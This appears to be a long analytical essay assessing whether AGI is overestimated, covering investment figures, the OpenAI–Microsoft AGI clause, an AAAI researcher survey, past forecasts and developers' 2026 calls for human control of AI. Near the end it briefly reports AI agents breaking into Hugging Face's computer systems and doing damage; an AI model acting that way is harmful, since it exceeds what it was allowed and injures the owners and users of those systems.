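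Some of Hanna and Bender's examples show that people with money or power do appeal to AGI. The investor Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the White House announcement of Stargate, a plan for AI data centres, in January 2025. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, said we need not worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also argue that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

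These examples are weaker evidence about causes and motives. Data centres are also useful for selling ordinary chatbots, and a legislator may oppose state laws because fifty sets of rules are a nuisance to business. The Senate removed the ban on state laws in July 2025, so the promise of AGI was not enough to get it passed. Nor do the speakers' statements show that AGI is "cover" for another purpose, since somebody who sincerely but wrongly expects AGI would say the same things as somebody who only wants the money.

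Marcus told the Royal Society that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on the premise that AGI is close. R&D World does not give a calculation behind the figure, and the total depends on what one counts. In April 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion and Microsoft's stake in it at $135 billion. Both figures reflect what investors think the company is worth, not money that anyone has spent.

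Citing Microsoft's annual report, Prior (2026) writes in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that the company recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. At the end of that year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months' worth of revenue at the same rate. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an unaudited outside estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that around 70 per cent of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

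If this estimate is roughly right, most of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from another AI company, OpenAI. OpenAI may pay for some of that with revenue from its own customers and some with money from investors who expect much larger sales later. Microsoft's AI revenue is therefore poor evidence of how much the final users of AI are willing to pay, which supports Marcus's worry that a great deal of business depends on one expectation.

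His phrase combines two bets, however. Investors can profit from a useful tool that never becomes general, and they can lose money on a general one if competition drives its price down. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who appeared with Marcus at the 2022 event that Kahn describes, considered language models worthless for understanding the human mind but compared them to snowploughs, which nobody minds using to clear a street. The return on a data centre depends on how much people want to use the models it runs, and at what price.

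### The AGI clause

For several years, one of the industry's most important contracts, between OpenAI and Microsoft, depended on whether AGI had been achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's statements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

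OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work but doesn't say how to measure it. In December 2024 The Information reported a much more exact test from a 2023 agreement, citing documents OpenAI had given investors. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A narrow but very popular product might pass that test, and a highly capable system might fail it if it cost too much to run. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

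The clause fits the critics' account in one respect, because the disputed word "AGI" could decide who controlled a very valuable technology. But OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one or none. The profit test and the panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI just because it suited the company.

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and the Irish Times reported that the companies had scrapped it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft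 enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel to decide whether AGI has been reached, and that OpenAI no longer has to announce it.

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. Microsoft was evidently willing to give up exclusivity to remove this risk, but this doesn't show that it thought AGI was near, because even a declaration it considered false could have led to an expensive dispute.

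After the change, Brockman could no longer have been trying to free OpenAI from Microsoft when he said in September that he thought "we're there". The company may still profit from appearing close to AGI, since the Irish Times reports that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but this is only a possible motive for his remark.

### What the money might have paid for instead

Chollet thinks the industry's overindulgence in language models has delayed the general intelligence their supporters want. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his judgement that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Marcus made a similar complaint in 2022, when he told Kahn that the billions of dollars and the talent going into deep learning might have been better spent on studying human cognition. He would prefer to combine neural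 networks for perception with older, rule-based methods for reasoning.

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without ChatGPT, so the figure of five to ten years is a guess. The argument also holds only if the money would otherwise have gone to other AI research. Mitchell's history gives some reason to doubt that, because the field has repeatedly gone through "springs" of optimism and generous funding and then "winters" of disappointment. After critical government reports in the early 1970s, support for AI fell sharply in Britain and the United States. McDermott warned in 1984 that if the technologies then in fashion failed, it could become impossible to get money "for anything connected with AI", and a second winter began about five years later. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, advisers told her to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

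So overestimating one approach may bring in money that rival approaches share for a while, and then reduce funding for all of them when it disappoints. Chollet's complaint is more convincing when applied to talented people, because a researcher who spends five years on language models can't spend them on something else.

The most systematic criticism of AGI as a goal is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Researchers who use the word can seem to agree on a goal when they don't. Its vagueness encourages claims that no experiment could refute. It makes deciding which abilities are valuable look like a purely technical choice. Luck or financial incentives can lead a field to adopt a goal without good reasons. The hope of generality lets people put off deciding what a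 system is for. The pursuit of AGI also leaves out communities that the technology will affect, as well as other disciplines.

The complaints office could easily buy a "general" agent, expect it to handle whatever comes in, and put off deciding when a complaint deserves a refund. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call such postponed decisions "generality debt". Someone would still have to decide, and that would be harder after the agent had answered thousands of customers.

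One example given of the trap of chance and incentives is the decades in which the field neglected deep learning, partly because its gatekeepers favoured other methods. The example is awkward because Marcus and Chollet say deep learning is now crowding out other approaches. It supports the recommendation to pursue several specific goals by several methods, but it also shows how badly the field can misjudge which approach deserves funding.

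Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that the field only needs a better definition of AGI, and admit that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. They still prefer to drop the goal, partly because the words "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong associations that even a careful definition wouldn't stop the hype. Later events support both sides. *A Definition of AGI*, published the same year, shows that a specific definition is possible by measuring ten abilities. But neither Huang nor Brockman used that definition when they announced AGI in 2026.

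### What researchers told the AAAI

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of the AI researchers who answered a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, thought scaling up existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. If the critics' account applied equally to everyone, most of these researchers should have expected today's methods to lead to general intelligence.

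The question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which covers more than language models and leaves open what counts as scaling. Someone could doubt that larger models would be enough but expect that adding memory or a new kind of training would be. Critics often lose these distinctions when they shorten the result to a claim that language models will never become generally intelligent.

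The sample also limits the result. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded, about 20 per cent of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and only 19 per cent a company's research department. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body. If the questions on AGI drew a share in this range, the 76 per cent is a share of about 150 to 260 people, who may have chosen the topic because they had strong views on it. They also answered before spring 2025, so none of them had seen the models of 2026.

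About 62 per cent of respondents thought that a system would need at least half its techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, to reach human-level reasoning. This answer is hard to assess because the Riemann proof came from a language model and a mathematician working with Lean, which is purely symbolic software. Those respondents could say that the proof showed they were right, while believers in language models could say that the model had most of the ideas.

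The survey supports the claim that expectations influence research. Inside Telecom's *We're Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say* reports that 79 per cent of respondents saw a mismatch between what people think AI can do and what it can actually do, and 90 per cent said the mismatch affected research. These are opinions about a cause, but researchers are in a good position to notice what gets funded. The results suggest that in 2025 companies, investors and the public overestimated AI more than the researchers who answered did.

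### Forecasts that were too early and too late

A history of failed predictions can make the field seem invariably overconfident. The first four predictions below come from Mitchell, and the others come from the disputes of 2020 and 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1960: within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can | They could not by 1980 |
| Claude Shannon, 1961: a robot not far from those of science fiction, in 10 or 15 years | None by 1976 |
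| Shane Legg, 2008: AI passes human level in the mid-2020s | Depends on the definition |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million fully self-driving cars in a year | None by 2020 |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers the same year |
| ARC Prize, March 2026: people will remain more efficient than AI at its games | Astra was more efficient on most levels within six months |
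| Metaculus forecasters, November 2026: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035 | Announced a week later |

The predictions that came true late or not at all were about the whole range of human work or action in the physical world, while those that came true sooner than predicted were about a single task with a clear result. Seven predictions chosen for their memorable outcomes can't establish a pattern, but this difference agrees with the rest of the evidence. It is also what we would expect if language models improve fastest on tasks where someone can check the answer.

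A fairer record includes ordinary forecasts as well as the embarrassing ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This seriously weakens the claim that the whole field overestimates AI. It weakens criticism of AGI less, because benchmarks are the sort of task on which the optimists have been right.

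Marcus's record is mixed in the same way. According to R&D World, he predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and some reactions to it in 2025 were indeed negative. He also said the trend behind scaling had begun to fade. The results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 contradict him if he meant that models would no longer improve quickly. But he may be right if he meant that larger models and more data would not be enough by themselves, because much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning and better tools.

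### Developers who want to slow down

Portfolio.hu, summarising Axios, reports that on 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke within hours of one another about keeping AI under human control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law requiring risk assessments, even for models used only internally, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Under the law, authorities could block a model, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable one to develop further abilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked for limits on superintelligence shared by all the leading laboratories, and said they would rather not build it than give up human control of the future. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the British prime minister's call for a global pact.

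Critics argue that when a company warns that its product may be dangerously powerful, it also advertises that power. This would explain why companies that depend on exaggerated promises would ask for a law that lets officials stop them, which would otherwise seem odd. Hanna and Bender treat the promise of abundance and the fear of extinction as two halves of the same myth. The AAAI report mentions the suspicion that companies stress extreme outcomes for their own benefit, but adds that one can reasonably wonder whether they gain from saying their technology will end humanity.

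David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Anthropic's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a large company shapes the rules to burden its competitors. He says a draft that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated in Congress would apply to models trained with a hundredth of the computing power of today's most advanced ones. Amodei says the rules he supports would fall only or disproportionately on developers of the most advanced models. Reading the threshold in the draft could settle much of this disagreement, but it would not show how capable the models are.

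A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while competing hard for customers, which suggests that its concern was at least partly sincere. A sincere belief can still be wrong, so the best evidence comes from outside the company. Hugging Face had its own evidence that AI agents can break into real computer systems.

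The case for superintelligence is weaker because it is a forecast and depends on the same reasoning about continuous progress that Dreyfus criticised. OpenAI proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one part of a common scale and calls it the closest thing to a model's "IQ". But a model can get better at predicting worked solutions without solving more problems, as the small Qwen models did. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, also supports measuring perplexity but says it is not enough by itself.

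### Ability, generality and speed

"Overestimating AI" can mean overestimating what a model can do now, how widely its abilities extend, or how soon it will do more. The critics' account is often presented as though these three errors occurred together.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate what models can do now depends on whether somebody checks the work. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up far above METR's estimate. On tasks with an exact test, critics have more often underestimated models, by treating one model's failure as a limit on all of them.

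People have often overestimated how fast AI would progress, and very little came of the promises of 1960. But since 2020, people have also been repeatedly surprised by how soon AI acquired a particular skill. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that AI forecasts are too optimistic, and a critic who relies on that rule will probably be wrong about the next benchmark.

The critics' best evidence is about generality. In the interview that R&D World describes, Huang said AGI had been achieved, but he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Wang inferred from one proof that AI had surpassed the difficulty of nearly every field. Both generalized from a real or plausible success in one kind of work to almost all work, which is the mistake Dreyfus described.

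The investment could still make sense, because a company can pay for a data centre with models that are good at programming and poor at everything else. Amodei's and Altman's proposals could also be timely. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage because they were skilled at attacking computers, whether or not they were generally intelligent.
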